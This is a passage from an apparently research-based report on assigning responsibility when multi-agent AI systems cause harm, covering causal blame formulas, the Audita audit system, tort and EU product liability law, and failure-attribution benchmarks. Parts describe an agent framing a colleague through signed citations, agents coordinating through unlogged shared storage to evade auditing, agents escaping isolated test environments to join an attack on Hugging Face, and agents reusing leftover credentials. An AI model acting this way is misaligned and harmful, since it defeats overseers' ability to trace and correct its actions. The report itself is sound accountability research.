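An agent can also lower its degree of responsibility by being ready to retry, because the degree falls as more things have to change to prevent the harm. In the earlier case where A would have installed the job on Tuesday if not on Monday, saving the records takes two changes, so A's degree drops from 1 to 1/2. If A had been ready to retry nine times, its degree would be 1/10, which makes a more determined agent look less responsible.

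Triantafyllou and colleagues found the same flaw in their assassin story. Their multi-agent definition pairs each cause with its contingencies, which are the other changes needed. For each pair, they compute an agent's score as m/k, where m is the number of the agent's actions in the cause and k is the number of actions in the cause and contingencies together, *not counting the agent's own contingencies*. A's planned retry on Tuesday is A's own contingency, so A's score is 1/(1 + 1 − 1) = 1.

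The agent's degree of responsibility is a weighted average of these fractions over all the combinations, whereas Chockler and Halpern's approach uses only the largest fraction. The average can therefore reflect how many chances an agent had. In the drawn five-card game described earlier, one player could have won for the team by opening with any of three other cards, and the teammate could have done so with either of two. Counting these alternatives shifted responsibility towards the player with three.

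The correction applies to each agent separately, so it can fail when several agents come from the same supplier. If a second agent from A's supplier had been ready to install the job on Tuesday, the contingency would belong to that agent, and A's score would be 1/2 again. To avoid this, an investigator would have to treat the two agents as one.

*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) shows that Shapley shares have a similar problem, since they don't guarantee that an agent gets at least as much blame when it performs worse. The paper's alternative, average participation, takes every group of agents in turn and divides the blame for the group's shortfall equally among the members who were pivotal to it. It gives a weaker form of the guarantee and never over-blames anyone, but the shares no longer add up to the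 whole loss.

### Audita

An agent or its supplier can also falsify the evidence behind a score. *Audita* (Du and Chen, August 2026) combines graded responsibility with a record designed to resist such falsification. The system was built for teams of robots that take orders from language models.

1. Every message contains its author, its content, the earlier messages it acts on, the effect it is meant to have, and a cryptographic signature. A recorder seals the messages in batches, so that any later change is detectable.
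2. The operator defines the harm as a condition on the recorded state, such as a robot coming within half a metre of a person. Audita follows the citations backward from the events that made this condition true.
3. A *production gate* drops every command whose intended effect didn't happen or didn't reach the harm.
4. Audita grades the remaining commands using the modified Halpern-Pearl definition. A cause with |X| parts that requires freezing |W| other variables gets the grade 1 / (|X| + |W|), and an agent gets the highest grade of any cause that includes one of its messages.
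5. Audita re-runs the incident without each cause. If the risk of harm doesn't fall by a preset margin, it doesn't report the cause. The re-run is exact if the company controls the models and random seeds, and statistical if it relies on an outside provider.
6. Separately, Audita checks whether each agent broke a duty that the operator had registered. Failing to send a required message counts as a possible breach and a possible cause.

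Audita finds an agent culpable only if it broke a duty and also contributed to the harm. On the server, the contribution requirement would rule out D because its later job deleted nothing, although D might still have broken a rule. A, B and C would each get a grade of 1, so only their duties could distinguish them. If the company had banned permanent jobs and required checks, A and C would be culpable and B would not. Culpability therefore depends heavily on the list of duties. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the standard of conduct, the culpability finding flipped in 69.8% of cases.

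The separate finding of breach protects agents from being framed. A malicious agent with a valid key can choose to issue a harmful command only when a colleague's harmless message is present, and then cite that message. This makes the colleague a but-for cause. Du and Chen ran two similar attacks in 600 simulated incidents. The innocent agent's grade rose to 1 every time, but Audita never classified it as culpable.

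Du and Chen also prove that an agent can't change its grade by splitting one command into several messages that are all needed. The proof doesn't cover messages that duplicate each other. If A installs two identical jobs, the smallest cause consists of both installations, and the formula gives A a grade of 1/2. Triantafyllou and colleagues' fraction, m/k, would be 2/2 = 1. A breach finding against A would stand under either measure, but a penalty based on the 1/2 grade would be lower because A installed a duplicate.

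### How Audita performed

The first set of tests used GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. A planner, three solvers, an aggregator and a verifier worked on each problem, and Du and Chen injected faults. In 138 of the 145 resulting failures they analysed, a solver made an error and the aggregator, which was supposed to catch it, did not. A method that attributes each failure to a single agent will miss one of the two causes in these cases.

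The second set, CulpaBench, simulates accidents in a robot facility, with 300 variations of each causal structure. The structures include duplicate causes, preemption, omissions and chains of delegation. The table gives the total difference between the reported and true responsibility scores, so lower totals are better.

| Method | GSM8K pipelines | CulpaBench, average of five structures |
|---|---|---|
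| Language model reads the whole log and names a culprit | 0.589 | 0.303 |
| Change one step at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| Shapley shares | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 | 0.367 |
| Audita | 0.170 | 0.000 |
| Audita without access to the correct answers | 0.159 | – |

Two of the CulpaBench structures had identical transcripts. In one, either of two commands would have caused the accident. In the other, a lock had stopped the second command from taking effect. Methods that read only the transcript had to give the same answer for both, while Audita distinguished them every time. In another 300 accidents that no agent had caused, Audita attributed none of them to an agent. The language-model judges always named an agent, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer.

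These results make Audita look somewhat better than it is. The true scores come from the same definition of graded responsibility that Audita uses, restricted to agents that broke a duty, so a method that ignores duties can't match them however good its causal analysis. A perfect score on CulpaBench shows that the program computes the definition correctly, not that the definition is right. Another limitation is that the judge was Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from 2024. On a smaller model's GSM8K failures, Shapley shares beat Audita by 0.041 to 0.111.

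Du and Chen based the CulpaBench structures on 42 public records of robot accidents, but none of those accidents had duplicate causes. Whenever several things went wrong, each was necessary for the accident. They took the duplicate case from legal and causal theory. Duplicate causes may be more common among software agents, since many copies of one model can make the same mistake.

Computing time roughly doubles with each additional command that might be a cause, from 0.92 seconds for 8 commands to 62.1 seconds for 14. At that rate, 30 commands would take about 47 days.

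### Influence that bypasses the messages

Audita's guarantees assume that agents influence one another only through recorded messages. Du and Chen state that an auditor who has only the record cannot see influence through a shared environment. A latent hazard works through that environment. B's move wouldn't cite A's installation, because B had never heard of the job. The deletion that cron launched on Thursday night wouldn't cite anyone. Unless the company records that deletion as the execution of A's command, the backward search cannot start. If the company does, the search reaches A but misses B.

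To measure the effect of unrecorded coordination, Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination between simulated agents off the recorded channel. Audita then missed 0.157 of the responsibility, but in 1,200 trials it never assigned an agent too much. However, B's degree is 1 whether or not A appears in the analysis, so a report that named only B would direct the company to the wrong problem even though it contained no inflated score. When a hazard lies on a shared disk, all of the influence may be unrecorded.

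Agents influence each other through shared storage without anyone telling them to. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave two agents complementary halves of a calculation and two others unrelated tasks. The instructions described each agent's store as its own workspace, and no prompt mentioned other agents. When the store was in fact shared, both agents with halves of the calculation reached the joint answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher rebuilt the experiment. They never did so with private stores. For one model, this influence depended on an instruction that seemed unrelated to other agents. When the researchers removed the instruction to check the workspace again before submitting, the model's use of another agent's entries fell from 50 of 50 runs to 1 of 50.

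The entries in the store did not show who wrote them, so an investigator with only the agents' messages could not have explained the correct answers. Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend separating each agent's part of a store and logging how the store is used. They also cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into an incident in July 2026. Agents in supposedly isolated OpenAI test environments had turned a shared cache of software packages into a message board. About 1,200 agents used it, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

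The company in the example could narrow the gap by adding AgentLoupe-style file labels to Audita's record. The job's label would then link the deletion to A, and the label on the records would link it to B, so the grading would cover both agents. But a citation in Audita is an admission signed by the agent that acted, while a file label is only an observation recorded by the operating system, with an unknown error rate.

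## Foreseeability, duty and later intervening acts

Almost any harm has contributors whom nobody would want to hold responsible. Besides A, B and C, the person who asked for more disk space and whoever bought a disk that was too small contributed to the loss of the records, but nobody would make the buyer pay for the repair. Courts narrow the list of responsible people by asking what duty each person owed the victim and what that person could have foreseen.

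AI agents are not legal persons, so nobody can sue A or B. The possible defendants are the company that deployed them, the suppliers that built them, and C if C is human.

### The hazard and the trigger in negligence law

To win a negligence case, a claimant generally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the harm in fact, which courts usually decide with the but-for test. The harm must also fall within the *scope of liability*, which limits the consequences a careless person must answer for. Older cases call this limit proximate cause or remoteness.

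A leading case involved a latent hazard. In 1951 the crew of a ship called the Wagon Mound carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, and the oil drifted under a wharf where welders were working. Two days later, molten metal from the welding ignited cotton waste floating in the oil, and the fire damaged the wharf and two other ships. The wharf's owner sued but lost in 1961, when the Privy Council in London, then a final court of appeal for Australia, held that the ship's operator was liable only for foreseeable kinds of damage. The trial judge had found that the operator could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water.

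The owners of the two damaged ships sued over the same fire and won in 1966. The evidence in their case showed that a competent ship's engineer would have known of a small risk of fire, and that avoiding the spill would have cost nothing. The wharf's owner could not have argued that the fire was foreseeable without implying that its own welders had been careless too. The two cases had different results, despite identical physical causes, because the evidence about what the crew should have known was different.

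The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless. In its best-known illustration, a hunter hands a loaded gun to a child, who drops it and breaks a toe. The hunter was careless because the child might shoot someone. A broken toe is outside that risk, so the hunter isn't liable for it.

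The same test covers later acts by other people. In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980), a contractor had put a single wooden barrier on one side of a hole in a street. A driver who had not taken his epilepsy medication had a seizure, drove through the barrier and hit a worker, who was burned by hot enamel. New York's highest court held that the driver's carelessness did not automatically relieve the contractor of liability. A car entering the site was the very risk a proper barrier would have guarded against, and the contractor did not have to foresee the precise sequence of events.

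H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that a free, deliberate and informed intervening act breaks the causal chain, while natural events and innocent mistakes usually don't. On this view, if someone drops a lit cigarette in the undergrowth and a breeze spreads the flames to a forest, that person caused the forest fire. But if the flames are dying when a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, the stranger caused it.

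### Who would answer for the deleted records

Courts in many countries restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, so a company that loses its own records would probably have to rely on its contracts. For a negligence case, suppose the company is a clinic whose records list patients' allergies, and on Friday a patient has a severe reaction because a doctor can't see the relevant entry.

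The clinic owes its patients a duty of care. It let an agent install a permanent deletion job in a shared folder without an effective check. This was careless because somebody might put needed files there, as B did. B's move is therefore part of that risk, like the car in *Derdiarian*, and doesn't break the chain of causation. The three-day delay between Monday and Thursday doesn't change this.

B acted last, but the people behind B have the best defence. Moving old files to a shared folder is routine, and they had no reason to expect a deletion job there. Their defence would be much weaker if the folder had been called "deleted nightly", or if B had listed the scheduled jobs and ignored the result.

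C did nothing, and courts are reluctant to hold people liable for failing to help. But C had been assigned to check new jobs, which can create a duty. If C is an employee, the clinic normally has to answer for C's negligence. If C is another AI agent, the clinic has no negligent employee to answer for, so the patient would have to show that the clinic was careless to rely on such a reviewer. Similarly, for A, the patient would have to show that people were careless in how they designed, chose, instructed or supervised it.

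A's supplier could be liable for a careless design if it knew that A tended to install persistent jobs when a single clean-up would do. Published tests in which harmless requests led agents to create such jobs make it harder for a supplier to claim that it could not have foreseen this behaviour. After OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed incidents in July and August 2026, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler suggested that whether an agent understood it was acting on real systems may affect how investigators judge foreseeability and supervision, without settling any question of legal intent. In the UK institute's case, agents reused credentials that earlier agents had left behind. The firm advises tying each machine identity to an owner, a purpose and a period of authorisation.

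Suppose an employee knows about A's job and moves the records into the folder to destroy them. Hart and Honoré would say this act breaks the causal chain. Under the Restatement, the answer depends on whether sabotage was one of the risks that made the clinic's conduct careless. The law has no settled answer if agent B does the same thing on purpose. Hart and Honoré were writing about human choices, and treating an agent's choice the same way could leave the patient with nobody to sue.

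### Defects that appear after sale

Product liability doesn't require the claimant to prove carelessness. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products, including software. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers earlier products.

Under the old rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after sale. The new directive keeps this defence except where the defect comes from software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety, and that cause is within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that can supply updates has enough control to lose the defence. Courts assessing a defect must also consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale and the foreseeable effects of other products used with it.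 A supplier that can still update agent A therefore can't rely on A having behaved well when it was sold.

An intervening act matters much less here than in negligence. If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the manufacturer's liability to the victim stays the same, although the victim's own fault can reduce it. The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. A court must presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely, but the defendant can rebut the presumption.

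The directive would not help the company in the original example, because only natural persons can claim and lost data count only if nobody uses them for professional purposes. A family's deleted photographs qualify. The clinic's patient could claim for personal injury.

The time limits also fit some delayed harms better than others. A claimant has three years from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the liable party. The right to compensation also expires ten years after the product reached the market, unless the claimant has already sued. This period extends to 25 years for latent personal injuries, which the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* describes as those whose symptoms are slow to emerge. A scheduled job that lies dormant and then injures someone immediately in year eleven doesn't seem to qualify, because the hazard was latent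 and the injury was not. The ten years also run from the product's sale, so a job that the agent installs in year nine has only about a year in which to cause damage that anyone can claim for. (A substantial modification of the product starts a new period.)

Member states must write these rules into national law by 9 December 2026, and several will miss the deadline. In September, the Drug and Device Law Blog (2026) counted twelve states with draft legislation and seven, including France and Ireland, without a published draft. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government still had no bill before parliament on 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). If a state is late, claimants generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company,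 but national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

National law still governs negligence claims. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for new liability rules, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act was enough.

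### Requiring both causation and knowledge

A proposal from May 2026 turns the combination of cause and foreseeability into a formula. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, define the causal contribution of a party p to a harm ω in a trajectory τ as

κ(p) = Pr(ω given τ) − Pr(ω given τ without p's decisions).

They then ask which harms the party could reasonably have foreseen from the information it had, or should have had. The standard is what a reasonably informed actor in the same role would have anticipated, so a supplier can't escape by declining to test its product. The party's responsibility ρ(p) must satisfy three conditions:

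- It is proportional to κ(p) if the harm was foreseeable to p at some time before it happened, and is 0 otherwise.
- All the parties' shares, plus a "residual institutional responsibility", add up to 1.
- A party that contributed to a harm it could foresee always has a share above 0.

In the clinic case, removing the decisions of any one of A's supplier, B's supplier or the clinic would have saved the records, so κ is 1 for each. If only A's supplier and the clinic could have foreseen the loss, B's supplier gets 0 and the other two get equal shares. But the conditions don't fix the size of those shares. They allow 1/2 each with nothing for institutions, 1/3 each with 1/3 for institutions, or 1/10 each with 8/10 for institutions. Hu and colleagues define the institutional share as whatever is left, so requiring the shares to sum to 1 can't make them precise, contrary to what they state.

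Like the but-for test, the formula also fails when there are duplicate causes. If two suppliers' agents install identical jobs that run at the same moment, κ is 0 for both suppliers and neither is held responsible, even if both foresaw the loss. The Restatement avoids this by treating each of two sufficient causes as a cause in fact.

Foreseeing a harm also differs from being careless about it. Any company that sells file-management software can foresee that a customer will someday lose a file, so the third condition gives it some responsibility for every loss it contributed to. Under negligence law, liability would depend on whether a careful company would have acted differently, which Audita's separate finding of breach is meant to establish. The formula also treats foreseeability as all or nothing, whereas Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame varies with how likely the agent thought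 each outcome was.

The timing condition, by contrast, suits latent hazards well. If A acts on Monday and its supplier learns on Wednesday that such jobs destroy records, Thursday's loss is foreseeable to the supplier while it can still send a warning. The Restatement similarly imposes a duty of care on people whose earlier conduct, even if blameless, created a continuing risk of physical harm.

Hu and colleagues haven't tested the formula on a real dispute. Their experiments measure how well monitoring programs recognise runs that are about to fail, not any party's contribution or knowledge. In their worked example, a web-browsing agent makes a misdirected search and then leaves for an outside search engine. They attribute the search to the developer of the agent's search skill and the departure to the platform operator, but they don't calculate any party's share.

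### A hazard that nobody foresaw

Suppose A's job is designed more carefully and deletes only files the system has marked as temporary. Months later, two other programs, each working as designed, interact in a way that no expert could have predicted and mark patients' records as temporary. The job deletes the records, and a patient is injured.

Nobody failed to take reasonable care, so under negligence law the patient bears the loss, as the wharf's owner did in 1961. Under Hu and colleagues' proposal, every party's share of responsibility is 0 and the institutional share is 1, but institutions bear that share only if they had the authority and capacity to close or absorb the gap and failed to do so. No standard or certificate could have prevented an unpredictable interaction, but a compensation fund could have covered the loss, so the result depends on whether some institution should have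 set one up. If none had the power to, nobody bears the institutional share, although the shares are supposed to account for all of the responsibility.

The patient has somewhat better prospects under the product liability directive. A's supplier can defend itself by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, which is harder than proving that the supplier itself was unaware of it. The supplier must also prove this for the period in which it controlled the product, so the defence would probably fail if researchers described the interaction in March, the supplier could have issued an update, and the loss occurred in June. Member states may remove the defence for particular kinds of product if they can justify doing so in the public interest. Even without the defence, the patient would have to show that A was defective, and the directive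 requires courts to consider only the *foreseeable* effects of other products.

### How people assign responsibility

Judges and jurors bring ordinary intuitions to these questions. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five studies with British and American participants, who read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts after a conversation with a user. Participants rated the AI and the user from 0 to 100 on causality, blame and foreseeability. In the second study, 52 to 56 people read each of three versions:

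| Version | Causality: AI / user | Blame: AI / user | Foreseeability: AI / user |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking | 62 / 82 | 47 / 87 | 52 / 81 |
| User asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 80 / 51 | 74 / 50 | 69 / 42 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 78 / 48 | 73 / 49 | 69 / 41 |

When the user ordered the crime, participants attributed it to the user rather than the AI. When the AI chose the method itself, they attributed the larger part of the crime to the AI, much as Hart and Honoré's principle would if the AI were a person. A jury with these intuitions might shift responsibility from a careless deployer to an agent that can't pay damages.

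The researchers also swapped the roles, so that an AI asked for money and a human chose to hack. Participants gave the human a causality rating of about 92, compared with 80 for the AI in the same position. When one ordered the other to hack, participants rated the human as more causal in either role.

Another study added a developer who had either ignored worrying test results or skipped the tests. Participants rated the developer as highly causal in both versions. Adding the developer lowered the user's ratings, significantly so when the AI had chosen the method, but hardly changed the AI's. Splitting the AI into a language model and a tool that carried out its plans had a similar effect. In the version where the AI chose to hack, the user's causality rating fell from 51 to 25, although the user had done the same thing and the ratings did not have to sum to a fixed total. A deployer might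 therefore look less responsible in court simply because its lawyers describe the agent as several components.

These stories told participants who had done what, and none included a dormant period or an unsuspecting second agent. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) studied people who had to work out which decisions had led to a bad result. Players commanded one side in a naval battle and made up to seven decisions about how to divide five aircraft between attack and defence. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to use for defence, and another recommended how many to use for attack. The researchers recruited 30 people and analysed six games from each of 26.

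Results depended mainly on the timing of the defence. Players did best when they sent defenders late and gradually, whereas the defence adviser tended to recommend sending several at once as soon as the enemy arrived. After a bad game, many players kept the same defence and delayed their attack instead, which mattered less. Players who had attacked early changed their timing much more often after bad games than after good ones (p = 0.002). A manager who reacted to the deleted records by telling B to avoid shared folders, while A's job kept running, would make a similar mistake.

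The delay in the game was only a few minutes, and a running score gave players some feedback before the end. Parakh and Feigh also infer the misattribution from how people played. They suggest that players may have blamed a weak defence and held back attackers as a reserve. If so, the players found the right problem but chose a poor remedy. The researchers asked players after each game where each adviser had gone wrong, but have not yet analysed the answers.

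## Finding the responsible step in agent logs automatically

The players in Parakh and Feigh's naval game had at most seven decisions to look back on. An agent's log can contain hundreds of steps, and a company with many agents collects more failed runs than its engineers can read. Researchers have therefore tried to automate the work of identifying the agent and the step responsible for a failure from the run's trace.

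To score a method, researchers need logs in which the responsible step has already been labeled. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, published Who&When, a collection of 184 logs in which teams of language-model agents failed to answer a research question. A program assembled a new team for each of 126 logs. The other 58, which are mostly longer, come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system of five agents. Three experts spent 84 hours choosing one agent and one *decisive step* for each log, which is the step labeled as responsible for the failure. In the first round, they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels.

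### Which step counts as decisive

The Who&When rule applies the but-for test to failed trajectories. An agent's mistake at a given step is decisive if correcting it would have made the trajectory succeed. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest is labeled decisive. The experts judged what a correction would have achieved without re-running the systems.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule for TraceElephant, its collection of 220 failed runs from three agent systems. It labels the earliest step after which every feasible continuation fails. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier fails to catch it two steps later, the verifier's step gets the label, because the run could still have succeeded until then.

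In the deleted-records example, the rules point to different parties:

| Rule | Responsible step |
|---|---|
| Earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run | A installs the job on Monday |
| Missed recovery by whoever was supposed to check | C doesn't check the job |
| First point at which every continuation fails | B moves the records on Thursday, or the job runs that night |

The last two rows both come from TraceElephant. Its verbal explanation points to C, who was responsible for checking. But the loss wasn't inevitable after C's omission, since B could still have put the records elsewhere, so the formal definition points to B's move. If someone could have moved the records back on Thursday evening, it points to the job's run, which isn't an agent's step. The two versions agree when the verifier has the last chance to prevent the loss. A latent hazard usually leaves later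 chances, so the formal definition tends to point to the trigger.

Both benchmarks also assume that exactly one agent acts at each step, so C can get the label only if the log shows C looking at the job and approving it.

The Who&When rule is ambiguous when a failure has duplicate causes. Suppose D installed an identical job an hour after A. Zhang and colleagues write that after a correction, later actions "are adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If that includes D's installation, A keeps the label. If the later agents act as they did before, D's job still deletes the records, so A's mistake isn't decisive and the label passes to B. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a rule for failures that no single correction can prevent, giving the label to the mistake whose correction reduces the failure most. That rule wouldn't apply here, because correcting B's move does save the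 records.

Another approach is to create the failure deliberately. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a set of 12,326 failed runs. The researchers inserted one error into each successful run and kept the runs that then failed. The inserted error is the label, so nobody has to judge it afterwards. But two identical logs could then have different labels. The label is A if the original run had a single clean-up and the researchers inserted the nightly job, but B if the job was already there and they changed B's choice of folder.

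### Ways of searching a log

The simplest method gives a language model the whole log and asks which agent and step were responsible. Zhang and colleagues also tried having the model read the log in smaller portions. In step-by-step reading, the model receives the log one step at a time and stops at the first step it considers mistaken. In binary search, it repeatedly decides which half of the remaining log contains the mistake, until one step is left.

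On the company's server, a method that reads the log one step at a time would reach A's installation before seeing anything from Thursday. It would have to identify the job as careless from Monday's entries alone, or miss it permanently. Binary search starts with the full log, but it can't recover if it chooses the wrong half at the start.

*Trained attributors* learn from failed runs in which the faulty step is already labelled. *StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) converts the text of each step into a list of numbers and passes the sequence through a small neural network that reads it in both directions. The network scores every step, and the method picks the step with the highest score. A language model wrote the roughly 4,200 failed runs used for training and recorded where it put the error in each.

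Such networks tend to pick late steps, where the symptoms are, so StepFinder subtracts a penalty that grows steadily from zero at the first step to a maximum at the last. For long logs, the maximum is 0.75. If A's installation is step 10 of 300 and B's move is step 290, A's penalty is smaller than B's by 0.75 × 280/299, or about 0.70. That roughly doubles A's odds relative to B's, whatever the two steps contain. This would help if installing the job was careless, but it would be misleading if installing it was sensible and B had ignored a warning.

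*Dependency graphs* show which steps used the results of other steps. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIEF, a three-stage system.

1. A language model divides the log into subtasks, notes what each agent observed, thought, did and obtained, and links steps that pass information on.
2. It writes down what a correct result for each subtask would look like. Working backward from the end, it looks for subtasks that fall short, then for the agents and steps within them.
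3. For each suspect step, it asks whether the error came from further upstream. It clears errors that a later step put right.

DCFA also separates recoverable slips from decisive errors. A later agent can redo a search that missed some information, but if an agent invents the missing content, later agents have trouble noticing and may build on it.

Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, go further in tracking how an error spreads. Their system, EMFA, starts at the step where the failure became visible and collects every step that fed into it. It then reads those steps in order and marks where an error enters, spreads, changes or disappears. A separate search looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. Each search contributes up to two candidates, and a language model judges which one,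 if corrected, would have prevented the failure.

Both systems build their links from the log, so like Audita they would miss the connection between A's job and B's move unless the company added file labels.

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while reading, rather than to its written answer. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran Who&When logs through seven small open models and recorded the activations at the end of every step. They trained probes to separate the labelled steps from the rest, then chose the highest-scoring step in each new log.

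These models process text from left to right, so the activations at the end of A's installation depend only on the text up to that point. Like a step-by-step reader, the probe can't use later events, so it can find A's step only if the installation already looked wrong on Monday.

### Scores on Who&When

The table gives each method's accuracy, in percent, at identifying the responsible agent and at identifying the responsible step. For methods tested both with and without access to the correct answer to the original question, it gives the accuracy without access.

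| Method | Short logs: agent / step | Magentic-One logs: agent / step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 / 19.1 | 12.0 / 4.2 |
| GPT-4o, whole log | 51.1 / 13.5 | 53.4 / 3.5 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 26.0 / 15.3 | 32.8 / 8.8 |
| StepFinder | – / 29.6 | – / 23.0 |
| CHIEF, with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.8 / 45.6 | 72.4 / 29.3 |
| EMFA, with GPT-4o | 66.7 / 50.0 | 74.1 / 32.8 |
| Probe on Qwen 7B | 61.9 / 47.6 | 60.7 / 28.6 |
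| Claude Opus 5, prompted directly | 66.7 / 50.8 | 82.1 / 35.7 |

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues reported that reading the whole log was the best method for identifying the responsible agent, with 53.5% accuracy, while reading step by step was best for identifying the responsible step, with 14.2%. These figures are averages over both kinds of log, with and without the correct answer provided. Whole-log reading identified the step only 8.7% of the time, below the 11.6% average expected from random guessing. On logs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods tested scored nearly zero.

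The same three methods were often wrong about individual runs, but all of them correctly identified which Magentic-One agent made the largest number of decisive errors overall. A company with hundreds of similar failures could use such a count to decide which agent to repair first. The count would not help explain a single loss of records, because there would be no other failures to average over.

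Newer models do much better with a plain prompt, but the evidence for the long logs is weak. Every Magentic-One score that Zheng, Wu and colleagues report is a multiple of 1/28, which implies that they tested on 28 logs instead of the full 58. Claude Opus 5 would then have found the right agent in 23 logs and the right step in 10. The older Opus 4.8 would have found the right step in 11. With so few logs, the 95% interval for Opus 5 is about 64% to 92% for the agent and 21% to 54% for the step. Who&When has also been public since 2025, so newer models may have been trained on its labels.

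EMFA's lead over CHIEF on the long logs is also small, at two logs out of 58. But EMFA reached 32.8% with GPT-4o, a 2024 model that scored 3.5% when it just read the whole log, so organising the search helps. CHIEF retrieves worked solutions to similar questions from the collections that supplied the benchmark's questions, and no comparable collection would exist for a company's server. Wang, Wu and colleagues also report 41.4% on the long logs for FAMAS, which re-runs the failed task repeatedly, but it needed the correct answer and about eight times as much text processing as CHIEF.

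The probes beat the best prompt on step accuracy for all seven models and both kinds of log. With Qwen 7B and the short logs, the probe found 47.6% of the failing steps, while the best prompt found 14.3%. Zheng, Wu and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say gap". To test whether the information is usable, they identified the parts of each model that attend to the failing step and fed the step those parts picked out into the parts that write the answer. This raised the Qwen model's own score to 30.2%, and it also beat the best prompt in every other combination of model and log type.

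The comparison somewhat favors the probes. The researchers trained them on the experts' labels and also used labels to find the parts of the model that attend to the failing step, while the prompted models saw no labels. Some of the gap may therefore come from learning where experts tend to put the label, rather than from knowledge the model had but failed to express. The finding also covers only models with at most 7 billion parameters. On the short logs, Claude Opus 5 did slightly better than the best probe just by answering the question.

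### Shortcuts in the training data

A trained method can also score well by learning an accidental pattern in how researchers made the data. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found such a pattern in Who&When Pro. In 311 runs of an agent playing a text game, the inserted error was almost always the last step with written reasoning, because the agent's reasoning wasn't recorded after the run resumed. Always choosing that step, without using the text, was right 99.7% of the time.

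Models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%, while GPT-4.1, without such training, scored 58.8%. They then added plausible reasoning to the later steps without moving the error. The trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, and the untrained models' scores fell by at most 9. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out Who&When Pro's single-agent runs because attribution on them is "nearly saturated". Shortcuts of this kind may partly explain the saturation.

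Xu and Gao also tested a probe on AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes inserted errors with natural ones, which agents made on their own. The probe found 77.8% of the inserted errors but 30.9% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%. Task type may explain part of the probe's gap, because all the coding failures were inserted and most of the failures in tool-using tasks were natural. Among the tool-using tasks alone, the gap was 8.5 points, which could be due to chance. The failures in Who&When are natural, so traces left by inserting errors can't explain the probes' success there.

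Delayed harms are rare, so anyone training an attributor to trace them would probably have to insert hazards artificially. If the inserted jobs all had similar names or wording, the attributor could learn to recognise those patterns and miss a job like A's.

### What the log leaves out

Who&When records what each agent wrote but not everything the agent was shown. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers couldn't reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures in the dataset from the outputs alone. TraceElephant therefore includes each agent's full input, along with a description of the system and its settings. To measure what this adds, the researchers tested a GPT-4o agent that could look up individual steps, first with the full record and then with parts of it removed.

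| Record available | Agent correct | Step correct |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| Without the system description | 57% | 23% |
| Without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

With the full record, the exact scores were 65.9% and 30.3%. Removing the inputs lowers accuracy more for the step than for the agent, because an output alone doesn't show whether an agent misread good information or relied on bad information. In the deleted-records example, B's input would show whether B had seen the scheduled job before moving the files, and so whether B was careless or unlucky.

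Chen and colleagues also had the method check its candidate steps by replay. It proposed up to three steps. For each one, it re-ran the system to that step, changed the input to prevent the suspected mistake, and examined the next three steps. This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, which means it identified the correct step in about seven more of the 220 runs. They kept the window short because chance differences build up in longer re-runs. A's job deletes nothing important for three nights, so a three-step window after the installation would probably end long before the loss.

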